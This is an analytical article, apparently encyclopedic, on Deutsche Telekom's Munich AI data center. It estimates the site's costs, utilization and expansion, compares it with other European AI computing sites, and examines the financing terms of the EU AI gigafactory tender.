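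On the February call, chief financial officer Christian Illek said that the group's investment spending rose by €900 million in 2025 and that roughly 70 percent of the increase came from the United States. That leaves about €270 million of the increase for everything outside the United States, including Telekom's German fiber network. A full set of servers for Munich would probably have cost more than that. Telekom may have paid for many of the servers in 2026, leased them, or cut its spending elsewhere, and a partner may have paid for some.

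The other clue is that Abolhassan expected T-Systems' earnings to grow more slowly in 2026 than the 14.4 percent of the year before, partly because of investment in AI and in cloud services under European control. His earnings measure excludes depreciation on equipment a company owns but includes the cost of leases, so buying servers would hardly affect it, whereas rent, electricity and staff would. T-Systems therefore seems to be paying a noticeable part of the cost of operating such services.

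Huang said in Berlin that the €1 billion was not a huge sum for companies the size of Nvidia and Telekom. This is certainly true of Nvidia, but for Telekom it depends on whether its American subsidiary is counted. The whole group had €19.5 billion left in 2025 after running costs and investments, most of it from that subsidiary. Outside the United States, Deutsche Telekom expected to have about €3.7 billion left in 2026, and €1 billion is more than a quarter of that.

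The project apparently received no subsidy. Schindera called it a "purely private-sector initiative", and the dpa report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung says Bavaria's premier Markus Söder praised it as an investment without state money. Telekom and SAP want to sell computing to public authorities, which could still bring in public money through fees. The German state also owns more than a quarter of Telekom's shares, partly through its development bank KfW, so it will share in any profit or loss.

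### What a billion euros would buy

The €1 billion comes to €100,000 for each of the 10,000 chips, or €800,000 for each of about 1,250 servers. It also comes to €67 million for each of the 15 megawatts originally planned for the site. As a rule of thumb, a new data center without its computers costs about €10 million per megawatt, and Polarise didn't have to build the shell, so most of the money must be for something other than the building.

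But €100,000 is also much more than a chip costs. Nvidia doesn't publish prices for its servers, and large customers negotiate. Resellers have typically asked about $500,000 (around €450,000) for a DGX B200, or €56,000 per chip. A server with eight RTX PRO cards might cost €100,000, or €12,500 per card.

The table shows the estimated cost of the first stage over five years, a common working life for AI servers. The estimate assumes the likely mix of 7,168 B200 chips and about 2,800 RTX PRO chips. The prices are round market figures, and any of them could be off by 25%.

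| | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 896 DGX B200 servers | €450,000 each | €403 million |
| 354 RTX PRO Servers | €100,000 each | €35 million |
| Network and storage | one-fifth of the server price | €88 million |
| Rent for space, power supply and cooling | €150 per kilowatt per month | €135 million |
| Electricity | 15 megawatts at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour | €99 million |
| Total | | €760 million |

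About €240 million remains for software licenses, staff, repairs and customer support. The equipment costs roughly €525 million. Even if all 10,000 chips were B200s, the servers, network and storage would cost about €675 million. The announced billion therefore probably includes several years of operation, the partners' spending on their own parts of the project, or both. It may also be generously rounded, since nobody has published a more precise figure.

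The table already includes Polarise's spending on the conversion, because Polarise has to recover it through the rent. Adding Macquarie's financing of up to €117 million would count the same money twice. Telekom and its partners could easily have double-counted too, by adding up what each company spends without subtracting what they pay each other.

### How full it is

There are five utilization figures from the data center's first nine months. On opening day, Kühn put utilization at more than a third, and Euro Security repeated that figure later that month. In April 2026, the American financial news site MarketBeat reported about 40 percent from Telekom's annual shareholders' meeting. In May, according to MarketBeat, Höttges said that the B200 chips were sold out and that utilization of the RTX chips had reached about 40 percent after three months. A figure of over 60 percent dates from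 September, but its origin is less clear than the others'. On November 9, Abolhassan said, "We are sold out."

The dpa report from that day opens with the claim that the data center was full shortly after it started. This can't be true of the whole installation if only 40 percent was in use in April, so the claim probably refers to the B200 chips.

The figures for May and September are harder to reconcile. If about 72 percent of the chips are B200s, all of them sold, and customers use 40 percent of the rest, then overall utilization in May was:

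0.72 × 100 percent + 0.28 × 40 percent = 83 percent

Four months later, "over 60 percent" would be an odd way to describe 83 percent or more, especially as demand was supposedly rising.

Telekom may have meant different things by "sold out" and "utilization", since a customer can book a chip and leave it idle. The SOOFI project's main training run, for example, lasted 50 days and used 253,000 chip-hours on up to 512 chips. If the team had reserved all 512 chips for the whole period, Telekom would have sold the entire pod, or 614,400 chip-hours, but the chips would have been in use only 41 percent of the time.

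The installation also grew during these months. The computer rooms were still unfinished in February, so the B200s that were sold out in May may have been only those already running. As technicians connected more servers, more chips could be in use even if the percentage stayed the same or fell.

The first stage may also have fewer B200 chips than Hirschfeld's count of 14 pods suggests. With all B200s sold and 40 percent of the RTX chips in use, an overall utilization of 60 percent would mean that only a third of the 10,000 chips are B200s. The September figure is too poorly documented to support that conclusion by itself, but the possibility matters again for the second stage.

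The "sold out" claim in November may not have covered every card. At the same press conference, Abolhassan said that customers mainly wanted the Blackwell chips, and that the other class of cards was harder to sell and needed more explanation. By "Blackwell" he evidently meant the B200, since the RTX PRO 6000 is technically a Blackwell chip too. The dpa report describes the first stage as fully utilized and makes no exception for the RTX cards. By then Telekom had probably sold most of them, but it is buying only the newer B300 for the second stage, which suggests that it doesn't expect much more demand for the RTX cards.

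Idle RTX cards would not cost Telekom very much. They make up more than a quarter of the chips but, at the prices assumed above, only about 8 percent of the cost of the servers. The 60 percent that were idle in May represented about €21 million of equipment, compared with €403 million for the B200 servers. Counting every chip equally therefore understates how much of the equipment, by value, was in use.

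### Why finding customers decides whether it pays

Abolhassan considers customers harder to find than money, space or electricity. He told reporters in November that everyone who offers a company those things eventually asks whether it can earn the money back and fill the machines, and that doing so takes sales work. He sees this as an advantage for Telekom, which already has many business customers.

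The argument suits Telekom, because T-Systems' main business is selling to large companies. It is also easier to make after finding an empty data center in the middle of Munich. A developer waiting years for a power line would probably put electricity first. But once a data center is running, the costs support the argument. An idle server has a lower electricity bill than a busy one, but it loses value just as fast and costs the same rent.

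The cost of each hour that a customer books is therefore:

cost per booked chip-hour = total cost / (chips × hours × share booked)

With €1 billion, 10,000 chips and five years of 8,760 hours each, the results are:

| Share booked | Cost per booked chip-hour |
|---|---|
| 33 percent | €6.92 |
| 40 percent | €5.71 |
| 60 percent | €3.81 |
| 83 percent | €2.75 |
| 100 percent | €2.28 |

Cloud companies have commonly charged between €3 and €6 an hour for a B200, depending mostly on the length of the contract. The Munich data center would lose money at any price in that range at its opening-day utilization, but could make a profit at most of those prices if utilization reached 60 percent.

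The table treats all chips alike, although an hour on an RTX card sells for much less. If the RTX cards earned nothing, each fully booked B200 would have to bring in about €3.19 an hour to cover the whole billion. That is near the bottom of the range, so the B200s being sold out, as Höttges said in May, probably matters more to Telekom than any of the overall percentages. The site's profit also depends on the prices in those contracts, which are not public, and on how far B200 rents fall once newer chips are widely available.

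T-Systems' sales target gives a rough upper limit on the income in the first year. In February 2026, Abolhassan aimed for €200 million of AI revenue for the year. That equals a billion euros spread over five years, but the target also includes T-Systems' AI consulting and software work, with almost 1,500 AI and data projects completed or underway. At that target, the Munich computers would bring T-Systems less than €200 million in 2026. Other parts of Telekom may also sell capacity there, and the first year, with rooms still unfinished, is a poor guide to the next four.

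Selling to smaller manufacturers can be slow. Abolhassan said that they need advice, because it isn't easy to build an industrial application from a general AI model. Telekom therefore offers 40 ready-made models in the data center. Large customers are easier to convince with a single result. Abolhassan's example was Daimler Truck, which he said can now test new vehicle functions in less than a day instead of seven. The other customers include Currenta, which runs chemical industry parks, and Noxtua, which makes AI software for lawyers.

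An expansion in Munich also has to compete for money with Telekom's share buybacks. In August 2026, Höttges told investors that buying back shares at the current price offered a return of around 10 percent, "better than any investment which we can do in these days". He was defending the buyback and wasn't talking about data centers. Telekom increased its buyback program by up to €3 billion that day, 12 times what it would announce for Munich in November.

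### The second stage

Telekom had not ruled out an expansion from the start. Höttges said in November 2025 that the company was "testing the waters" to see whether it could compete in this market. In February 2026, Abolhassan promised investors more capacity if customers asked for it. By May, Höttges was considering an expansion because the Blackwell capacity had sold out, according to TelcoTitans' *DT mulls Munich AI Factory expansion as customers soak up capacity*. The trade publication called Telekom's approach "cautious".

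Höttges announced the second stage on November 9, 2026. Telekom will add B300 chips, which Nvidia also sells as Blackwell Ultra, to the B200 systems in the Tucherpark. Bernhard and dpa both report that the number of chips will double and the site's power will rise to 20 megawatts. Telekom is investing just under €250 million. It did not say how many chips it is adding or when they will arrive.

The B300 has much more memory than the B200 and is about one and a half times as fast at 4-bit arithmetic, which suits large language models. In return, Nvidia cut its 64-bit speed to a small fraction of the B200's. Customers whose engineering simulations need 64-bit precision will still want the older chips, so the expansion mainly helps customers who train and run AI models.

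Germany's digital minister Karsten Wildberger said at the event that the data center would also use chips from Sparxity, a start-up in Dresden. The dpa report gives neither a number nor a date. The chips would be the data center's first AI processors from a company other than Nvidia, but a young company is unlikely to supply thousands of them soon.

### Whether the number of chips can double

Ten thousand more chips would fill 1,250 servers. At about 14 kilowatts each, these could draw 17.5 megawatts, but 20 megawatts is only five more than the 15 already planned for the site. €250 million would also be too little, since it comes to €25,000 per chip, a quarter of the first-stage figure. A server with eight B300s probably costs about €500,000, or €62,500 per chip, excluding switches, cables and cooling.

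The table shows how the power and the investment per chip change with the size of the addition.

| Added B300 chips | Power at full load | Investment per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17.5 megawatts | €25,000 |
| 5,000 | 8.8 megawatts | €50,000 |
| 2,900 | 5.1 megawatts | €86,000 |

Only the last row fits both figures. If the network adds a fifth to the server price, each chip costs about €75,000. At that price, €250 million buys about 3,300 chips, close to the 2,900 that five extra megawatts can run. The investment also comes to €50 million per additional megawatt, which is much closer to the first stage's €67 million than the figure for a full doubling would be.

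Some reports nevertheless give a total of 20,000 chips, including IT-Times' *Deutsche Telekom verdoppelt Kapazitäten in Münchner KI-Fabrik auf 20.000 Nvidia-GPUs* (2026). According to Bernhard, Telekom didn't specify the number, so someone may have doubled the familiar 10,000.

Bernhard and dpa both report that the site's power is rising to 20 megawatts. In the headline of *NVIDIA B300*, a report for the German hardware site Hardwareluxx, Schilling (2026) writes that it is rising by 20 megawatts. Writers easily confuse the German words *auf* ("to") and *um* ("by"), and "to" is more plausible here. Twenty additional megawatts would run 10,000 B300s, with a little left for switches and pumps, but the site would then draw about 35 megawatts. That is nearly twice the upper end of Windeck's estimate of what its power supply and cooling can support. The same €250 million would also have to cover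 a new grid connection and a much larger cooling system.

A lower power draw in the first stage can't explain the difference by itself. For 10,000 B300s to fit within 20 megawatts, the existing servers would have to draw no more than 2.5 megawatts. Even if all 10,000 existing chips were RTX cards, their servers could draw nearly nine megawatts.

Telekom could also limit the power of all its servers. The old and new ones together could draw about 33 megawatts, so they would have to stay at around 60 percent of their maximum, and even that would leave no power for cooling. Servers often run below their maximum, but customers training large models want the full speed they pay for, and Telekom would be buying expensive chips without using their full speed.

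€250 million might be only part of the cost if Telekom leases the new servers or a partner pays for some of them. This would make 10,000 chips affordable but would not provide any more electricity. A full doubling therefore depends on favorable explanations for both the money and the power.

The figure of about 3,000 added chips requires only one assumption, that "double" refers to something other than all 10,000 chips. The word probably doesn't refer to computing power, because 2,900 B300s would raise the site's 4-bit speed by only about 55 percent.

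It could refer to the B200 class alone. Abolhassan calls only those chips "Blackwell", and Bernhard writes that the number of "high-performance chips" is doubling, a term that might exclude the RTX cards. In that case the first stage would have about 3,000 B200s and 7,000 RTX cards, and their servers could draw about 11.5 megawatts. With switches, storage and a PUE of 1.2, the facility would need almost exactly 15 megawatts. Commerz Real expected the site's power draw to rise gradually to that level. The B200s would also make up close to a third of all the chips, the share implied by the September utilization figure.

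However, this mix doesn't explain the first stage's cost well. At the prices used above, its servers would cost only about €260 million, leaving nearly three-quarters of the €1 billion for everything else. The mix would also mean that more than half of Hirschfeld's 14 pods contain RTX cards, although a pod of 512 chips matches Nvidia's design for the B200.

Alternatively, Telekom or the press may have used "double" loosely. The dpa report says at one point that the capacity will "practically" double. Either way, the evidence favors an addition of roughly 3,000 chips, for a total of about 13,000. Telekom hasn't said how many chips it will add, which is a little strange given how heavily it advertised the first 10,000.

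### The planned third step

Telekom is planning a third step, but the Tucherpark will have no room for it, and Höttges didn't say where Telekom would build it. Bernhard reports that Telekom is considering doing more in Bavaria with partners but has made no investment decision, and dpa adds that the decision depends on workable financing. It is unclear whether the third step is the same project as the possible EU gigafactory, for which Höttges has set separate conditions.

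Abolhassan says he could fill "six to seven" additional floors. The first stage occupies two floors, each with about 5,000 chips and 7.5 megawatts of power. At the same density, the additional floors would hold 30,000 to 35,000 chips and draw around 50 megawatts. They would cost €3 billion to €3.5 billion at the first stage's price per floor.

He was describing a sales pipeline, which normally includes companies that are still negotiating or only interested. Telekom has committed much less. Its €250 million would pay for about half a floor at the first stage's cost. The rest of the pipeline will need another building, which may not have a stream next to it. Polarise plans a 30-megawatt site at the old radio station in Amberg, but neither company has said that Telekom will be a customer there.

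## How its size compares with other European AI data centers

The Munich data center's rank in Europe depends on what is measured. The most useful comparison is JUPITER, a publicly funded supercomputer at the Jülich research center west of Cologne, because more is known about it than about most company sites. Munich's announced cost is twice JUPITER's, its planned power is about the same, and it has fewer than half as many chips. Its speed ranges from less than 1 percent to about three-quarters of JUPITER's, depending on which two exaflop figures are compared.

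### Why the rankings disagree

Cost is the weakest measure of a data center's size. insideHPC's *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2025) gives a total investment of €500 million for JUPITER, against about €1 billion for Munich's first stage. Both sums probably include running costs as well as hardware. A ranking by cost would also place a data center higher if its owner paid more for the same machine.

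Chip counts are a better measure, but they don't distinguish old chips from new ones. *LEONARDO* (2023), which describes the Bologna supercomputer of that name, counts about 14,000 chips, well above Munich's total. But those are A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, and each is several times slower than a B200. Companies also advertise chips long before they install them. Telekom was promoting its 10,000 chips in November 2025, before customers could use any of them.

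Exaflops mislead most, because the same chip has many speeds. *Towards Electronic Structure-Based Ab-Initio Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2021) lists the A100 at 9.7 teraflops for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and 312 for 16-bit arithmetic on its AI circuits, a factor of 32. JUPITER has at least three published speeds:

- TOP500's *JUPITER Booster*, an entry in the main supercomputer ranking, gives 1 exaflops, measured with a 64-bit test.
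- HotHardware's *Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER Goes Live With 24,000 NVIDIA Chips* gives more than 40 exaflops for AI.
- Digitalisation World's *Supercomputer sets new energy efficiency standards* expected well over 70 exaflops at 8 bits.

The last two probably differ because of the shortcut that lets Nvidia chips skip zeros. JUPITER's chips should reach about 47 exaflops at 8 bits without it and twice that with it. The B200s in Munich reach about 32 exaflops at 8 bits, though Telekom's own figure of 0.5 exaflops is far smaller than any of the AI figures.

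Megawatts are harder to exaggerate, since every chip needs power and the grid connection sets a limit, but published figures can describe different things. The TOP500 entry lists 15.8 megawatts for JUPITER during the speed test, while Digitalisation World gives an estimated average of 11. Munich's 15 megawatts is the planned figure for the first stage. Megawatts also don't measure how much computing a site gets from its electricity, and newer chips usually get more. The fairest comparison therefore uses megawatts together with a chip count adjusted for the chips' age.

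### Converting old chips into new ones

A simple way to adjust for age is to count every chip as a fraction of a B200, using its speed at 16 bits, the precision at which the SOOFI team mainly trained its model:

B200 equivalents = number of chips × speed of one chip / speed of one B200

*Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) puts JUPITER at 23,536 GH200 chips. The GH200 combines an ordinary processor with a GPU from Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. Nvidia rates that GPU at about 989 teraflops at 16 bits, and the B200 at 2,250, both without the zero-skipping shortcut. So JUPITER has:

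23,536 × 989 / 2,250 = about 10,300 B200 equivalents

Munich's chips also need converting to B200 equivalents because some are the slower RTX PRO 6000, each worth about two-ninths of a B200. With the likely mix of 7,168 B200s and 2,832 RTX cards, the first stage equals about 7,800 B200s, three-quarters of JUPITER's total. If the first stage has only about 3,000 B200s, which is less likely but possible, the total falls to about 4,600.

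This method ignores memory and the network between the chips, which often determine how fast a real training job runs. It also understates how well Blackwell chips run finished models, because they can calculate at 4 bits and Hopper chips can't. For that kind of work, Munich could match or beat JUPITER.

### What is already running

*Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (2025), a paper on climate simulation, lists Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer, at 10,752 GH200 chips, which is close to Munich's raw count. Isambard-AI, a British government-funded machine at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 GH200 chips, according to the university. The table also includes LEONARDO to show how much the conversion reduces the figure for an older generation of chips.

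| Site and owner | In operation since | Chips | B200 equivalents | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Jülich (EU and German public bodies) | September 2025 | 23,536 GH200 | 10,300 | 15.8 MW | €500 million |
| Munich, first stage (Telekom and partners) | February 2026 | nearly 10,000 B200 and RTX PRO 6000 | 7,800 | 15 MW planned | about €1 billion |
| Alps, Lugano (Swiss public research) | 2024 | 10,752 GH200 | 4,700 | about 7 MW | – |
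| Isambard-AI, Bristol (University of Bristol) | July 2025 | 5,448 GH200 | 2,400 | about 5 MW | £225 million |
| LEONARDO, Bologna (EU and Italian public bodies) | 2023 | about 14,000 A100 | 1,900 | about 7 MW | €240 million |

Munich is second in this group, but the ranking depends on the task. Munich would be more useful than Alps for training a language model, but less useful for climate research. *Computing the Full Earth System* gives Alps a measured speed of 0.435 exaflops at 64 bits, while Munich's B200s could theoretically reach 0.27.

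The group leaves out most commercial data centers because cloud companies rarely say how many AI chips they have at one site. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all run large sites in Europe and could easily have one bigger than Munich. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, announced in 2024 that it would triple its site at Mäntsälä in Finland to 75 megawatts, with room for up to 60,000 chips. If it finished by late 2026, which seems likely, the Finnish site has five times Munich's power. There is also a second exascale machine, Alice Recoque in France, which EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) already lists among its deployed systems. EuroHPC JU is the body through which the EU and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers.

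### What companies have announced

The next table lists announced capacity, whether or not it is running. The numbers are the companies' own, mostly from 2025, and plans of this size often change. Several of the sites use the GB300, a version of the B300 that shares a board with an Nvidia CPU. It is about 1.1 times as fast as a B200 in 16-bit calculations.

| Site | Companies | Planned chips | B200 equivalents | Power | Announced money | Status when announced |
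|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris | Mistral | 13,800 GB300 | 15,300 | 44 MW | $830 million in loans | March 2026: to open by mid-2026 |
| Sines, Portugal | Nscale, for Microsoft | 12,600 GB300 | 14,000 | about 24 MW (estimate) | – | October 2025: chips from early 2026 |
| Narvik, Norway | Nscale and Aker | 100,000 Nvidia chips | about 110,000 if all are GB300 | 230 MW | about $1 billion for the first 20 MW | July 2025: to be complete by the end of 2026 |
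| Lübbenau, Germany | Schwarz Group | up to 100,000 | depends on the chip | 200 MW | €11 billion | November 2025: under construction, first stage by the end of 2027 |

Mistral is France's best-known AI model developer, Nscale is a British company that builds AI data centers, and the Schwarz Group owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. Mistral's site and Sines were both due to start before late 2026. If they did, each now has nearly twice as much AI computing as Munich's first stage, with only about 30 to 40 percent more chips. Munich's second stage will narrow the gap. Its budget and power supply have room for about 3,000 B300s, which would raise the site to roughly 10,800 B200 equivalents, slightly more than JUPITER.

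The Mistral loan works out to about $60,000 per chip. At that price, the €250 million for Munich's second stage would pay for far fewer than 10,000 chips.

The data center in Lübbenau, in a former coal-mining region southeast of Berlin, is the closest German comparison. When complete, it will have 200 megawatts of power, about 13 times as much as Munich. At €11 billion, it comes to €55 million per megawatt, a little less than Munich's €67 million. The similar cost per megawatt suggests that Munich is a small version of the same kind of project.

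American sites are even larger. heise online called Munich "rather small" beside Microsoft's plans in Wisconsin. Public figures are clearer for the site in Abilene, Texas, which the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI and Oracle. Crusoe announced eight buildings with a total of 1.2 gigawatts and up to 50,000 chips each. At full size, the site would have 80 times Munich's planned power and more than 50 times its adjusted chip count. Brühl and colleagues compared Munich with the whole Stargate program, which covers several sites, including Abilene. They put the program at $500 billion and 50 times as many chips as Munich.

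### Whether it is one of Europe's largest

Telekom has claimed since the project's announcement that the site is "one of the largest AI factories in Europe". Schindera used those words in November 2025, and T-Systems' *Germany's first AI factory for industry goes into operation* (2026) repeated the claim in February. At the opening, Windeck called the site one of the smaller AI data centers currently planned in Germany.

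Both descriptions can be correct, because Telekom was comparing Munich with AI data centers in Europe, most of which were still small or unfinished, while Windeck was comparing it with data centers planned in Germany. At 15 to 20 megawatts, Munich is much smaller than Lübbenau. Even the 30-megawatt site that Polarise wants to build at Amberg would have at least one and a half times Munich's power.

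Telekom's claim was reasonable in February 2026 if it referred to the finished first stage. Among sites with published chip counts, only JUPITER was clearly larger after adjusting for age. On opening day, when the computer rooms were far from complete, Munich may have had less computing than Alps. The claim was weaker by late 2026. Mistral, Nscale and Nebius all planned to have larger sites running by then, and Munich would drop to fifth or lower if they did so. It might still be in the top ten, but nobody has a complete list.

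Agile Robots went further, calling the site Europe's largest AI factory in the title of its opening-day article. This was wrong unless "AI factory" excludes JUPITER. The term is loose enough for that, since EuroHPC JU also uses it for 19 publicly supported centers that help start-ups and smaller companies use AI. Huang made the most careful claim in Schindera's other announcement, where he spoke of "one of Germany's largest GPU deployments", which Munich plainly is.

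### The 50 percent claim

Telekom also says that the Munich data center greatly increases Germany's AI computing power, but descriptions of the increase differ. Schindera wrote that computing power will rise "by around 50 percent". A Deutsche Telekom subsidiary says "up to 50%" on its website, which gives only a maximum. Windeck reported, citing Telekom, that the new data center will provide around 50 percent of the AI performance "that could currently be booked in Germany as a whole".

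Many readers will take Windeck's sentence to mean that Munich provides half of all German AI computing, which is a much bigger claim than Schindera's. If Germany had 100 units of capacity and Munich added 50, Munich's share of the new total would be one-third. To provide half, Munich would have to add 100 units, doubling the country's capacity.

The two agree if "currently" means before Munich opened, because 50 percent of the bookable performance is then 50 units, the same as Schindera's increase. The headline of Windeck's article supports this reading, since it says the site will boost German AI performance "by half". The remaining difference is that Windeck mentions only computing that can be booked, while Schindera refers to all AI computing power in Germany.

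Telekom hasn't published the baseline, so the claim can only be tested against known machines. The obvious ones are JUPITER and its predecessor, the JUWELS Booster, both in Jülich. *Application-Driven Exascale* (2024) says the JUWELS Booster has 936 servers with four A100 chips each, or 3,744 chips. That is equivalent to only about 500 B200s. The table shows what Munich would add to different baselines.

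| Baseline | Size of baseline | Munich | Increase | Munich's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER at 64 bits, theoretical maximum | 1.23 exaflops | 0.27 exaflops | 22 percent | 18 percent |
| Both Jülich machines, raw chip count | 27,280 | 10,000 | 37 percent | 27 percent |
| JUPITER's measured speed against Telekom's figure | 1 exaflops | 0.5 exaflops | 50 percent | 33 percent |
| Both Jülich machines, B200 equivalents | 10,900 | 7,800 | 72 percent | 42 percent |

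The calculation in the third row gives exactly the advertised number. Telekom may have divided its 0.5 exaflops by JUPITER's one exaflops. If so, the claim mixes precisions, because JUPITER's figure is a 64-bit measurement and Munich can't reach 0.5 exaflops at 64 bits. The claim would also ignore every other AI computer in the country. This explanation is a guess, but it needs fewer assumptions than any other.

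A proper count could still give a similar result. For Munich's 7,800 B200 equivalents to be a 50 percent increase, Germany must have had about 15,600 beforehand. The Jülich machines provide 10,900, which leaves 4,700 for cloud companies, universities and manufacturers combined. That equals about 10,700 Hopper chips, which is believable for 2025 and possibly low. If these organizations had more, Munich's contribution would be smaller than 50 percent.

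Telekom may have left JUPITER out if it counted only computing that customers can book. EuroHPC JU says researchers, companies and public authorities can all use its supercomputers, but they have to apply through access calls. That probably wouldn't count as booking for a car manufacturer with a secret design and a deadline. For the 50 percent figure to hold without the Jülich machines, German commercial data centers and smaller public ones would need to have about 35,000 Hopper chips. There is no public count that could confirm or rule this out.

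The claim is therefore plausible if it means a rough increase, but there is no support for the idea that Munich provides half of Germany's AI computing. The claim also describes Germany around the time of the announcement. The Lübbenau data center alone would reduce Munich's share to a small fraction of the country's total.

### What the EU means by a gigafactory

The EU wants to help finance AI gigafactories, sites several times the size of JUPITER. Unlike "AI factory" in company announcements, the term has a definition. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires a gigafactory to have at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as the most powerful existing European AI factories. Three to four times JUPITER's count is about 71,000 to 94,000 processors.

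According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), the call provides for up to seven sites, four with at least 75,000 chips and three with at least 100,000. The smaller type would have at least seven and a half times as many chips as Munich's first stage. If each chip used as much power as in a DGX B300 server, 75,000 chips would draw about 131 megawatts and 100,000 about 175, before cooling. The gigafactory of more than 100 megawatts that Höttges described would be roughly the smaller type.

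The headline investment in the AI gigafactories is €30 billion, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Only about €1 billion of the public money is committed, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. Germany is one of 18 countries that signed the joint purchasing agreement.

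Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU envisages another €4 billion from its next long-term budget, which governments have not yet agreed. Countries have to at least match the EU's share in both phases, which would bring the public total to €10 billion. For now, the EU's firm €1 billion and the countries' matching €1 billion would cover 6 to 7 percent of the cost of seven sites, at the Commission's estimated minimum of €4–5 billion each.

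That estimate looks low. Seven sites of the minimum sizes would have 600,000 chips, so €30 billion allows €50,000 per chip, including the building. A B300 with its share of the network probably costs about €75,000 at the prices used for Munich's second stage, which would bring the chips and networking alone to €45 billion. Buyers of 75,000 chips should get a large discount and could also save by installing them in stages as prices fall, but the gap is wide.

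### Why the EU buys computing time instead of paying for construction

The law behind the program allowed the EU to support a gigafactory either by paying part of the cost of the computers or by promising to buy computing time worth an equivalent amount. The tender uses only the second option, so a consortium has to raise all the money first, and the public buyers start paying when the computers are running.

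Officials argue that a guaranteed customer makes it easier to raise private money. EuroHPC JU writes that public funding will act as an "anchor customer" and reduce the risk of the large investment. T-Systems played the same role for Polarise in Munich. Open Future quotes the tender as promising operators "exceptional revenue predictability". The public buyers also get computing time for researchers and authorities, and they don't pay for a site that never opens.

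Under the guarantee, the EU will buy computing time worth no more than 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, according to Open Future. If the participating countries only match that, the public total is 34 percent, and the consortium has to find customers for the rest. The tender allows it to sign up large American cloud companies as additional anchor customers, and these companies may run their own services on the site outside its general sovereignty rules.

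Open Future considers this a contradiction, because the program is meant to make Europe less dependent on those companies. The objection would be especially awkward for Telekom, which markets its Munich service as independent of American clouds. But a strict ban on such customers would leave the operator with an even larger share of the capacity to sell.

### Why Höttges finds the tender hard to finance

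Telekom was interested in a gigafactory before the Munich data center opened. In June 2025, Deutsche Telekom said that its industrial cloud with Nvidia would "pave the way" for one. By November, Schindera was stressing that the Munich project was independent of the EU program and calling it a "speedboat" for companies that wanted to start at once. When the EU opened the tender in July 2026, Rhein-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität* (2026) named Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the Schwarz Group's technology division, as rivals for a site.

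At the press conference on November 9, 2026, Höttges said that Telekom was "somewhat disappointed" by the tender. According to Bernhard, Höttges said the original plan had been for 30 to 35 percent utilization, but this applied only to the computing part, so operators could reach at most 10 to 15 percent. They would also have to reserve 60 percent of the capacity for the public sector, leaving them with high costs for idle machines. Höttges said that Telekom's investors could not finance this at the moment.

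The first figure matches the tender well. Twice 17 percent is 34, so Höttges was almost certainly talking about the guaranteed public purchases and not about all customers. His lower figure of 10 to 15 percent makes sense if he compared those purchases with the whole cost of a gigafactory, including the building, electricity and staff, and if computing equipment makes up 30 to 45 percent of that cost. In Munich, equipment is probably about half of the announced billion. At that share, the purchases would cover 17 percent of the total cost. Höttges' range is somewhat pessimistic by that standard, but he is right that the purchases would cover much less than a third of all costs.

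Portugal's bid suggests the real share could be lower still. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports up to €200 million of national money for computing time, with EuroHPC matching it. The combined maximum of €400 million is 8 to 10 percent of the cost of a €4–5 billion site.

The 60 percent reservation is the more serious complaint, but the figure comes from Höttges, and EuroHPC JU's announcement doesn't mention it. If he is right, public buyers would pay for 10 to 15 percent of the capacity while 60 percent had to stay available to them. The operator could sell only the other 40 percent to others, so at most 50 to 55 percent of the capacity would earn money. At Munich's cost of €2.28 per chip-hour when fully booked, each paid hour would then cost €4.15 to €4.56. Munich is sold out and still has to compete with clouds that charge between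 €3 and €6.

If "hold" means that an operator may sell reserved hours no public customer wants, much of the idle cost disappears, and the reservation is closer to a right of first refusal. If it means the hours have to stay free in case a university needs them, the business is very hard to finance. The Commission's argument about predictable revenue works only if the public sector pays for most of what it reserves.

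Finding customers for the rest would be hard in any case. Abolhassan says he could fill six or seven more floors in Munich, which implies demand for about 30,000 to 35,000 chips. Even if all those prospects signed contracts, they would fill less than half of the smallest gigafactory. The SOOFI project, one of the best-known German AI efforts, used at most 512 chips for its main training run, or 0.7 percent of 75,000. Open Future says the program assumes that European demand will grow into this type and scale of infrastructure. Supporters can answer that nobody in Europe trains larger models partly because Europe lacks the computers to do so, and the quick sale of Munich's B200s somewhat supports this argument.

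Höttges also had a reason to sound unhappy, since he was a possible bidder in a tender that was still open, and public complaints can lead to better terms. He told reporters that Germany absolutely needs one or more gigafactories, and that Telekom doesn't need one itself but would build one if it could make money. Telekom preferred Bavaria as the location but had made no final decision.

Other companies seem less discouraged. A week after the press conference, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reported a joint bid by Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton. Polarise (2026), Telekom's partner in Munich, had announced in August that it intended to join a consortium. However, announcing a bid requires little commitment, and none of these companies has shown that banks will lend on the tender's terms.

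The tender's original deadline was November 12. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the EU had moved it to December 3 after receiving no bids. Bidders for large public contracts usually submit in the final days, so the lack of bids was less worrying than it sounds. On November 5, EuroHPC JU postponed the deadline for one of the tender's two parts again, to February 4, 2027, because governments needed more time to approve their contributions. The deadline for the other part remained December 3.

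EuroHPC JU originally planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months, so Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target. With bids for one part arriving only in February, late 2028 is more realistic for those sites. That would still be fast for a new data center of more than 100 megawatts. By then, the B200s in Munich will be nearly three years old.
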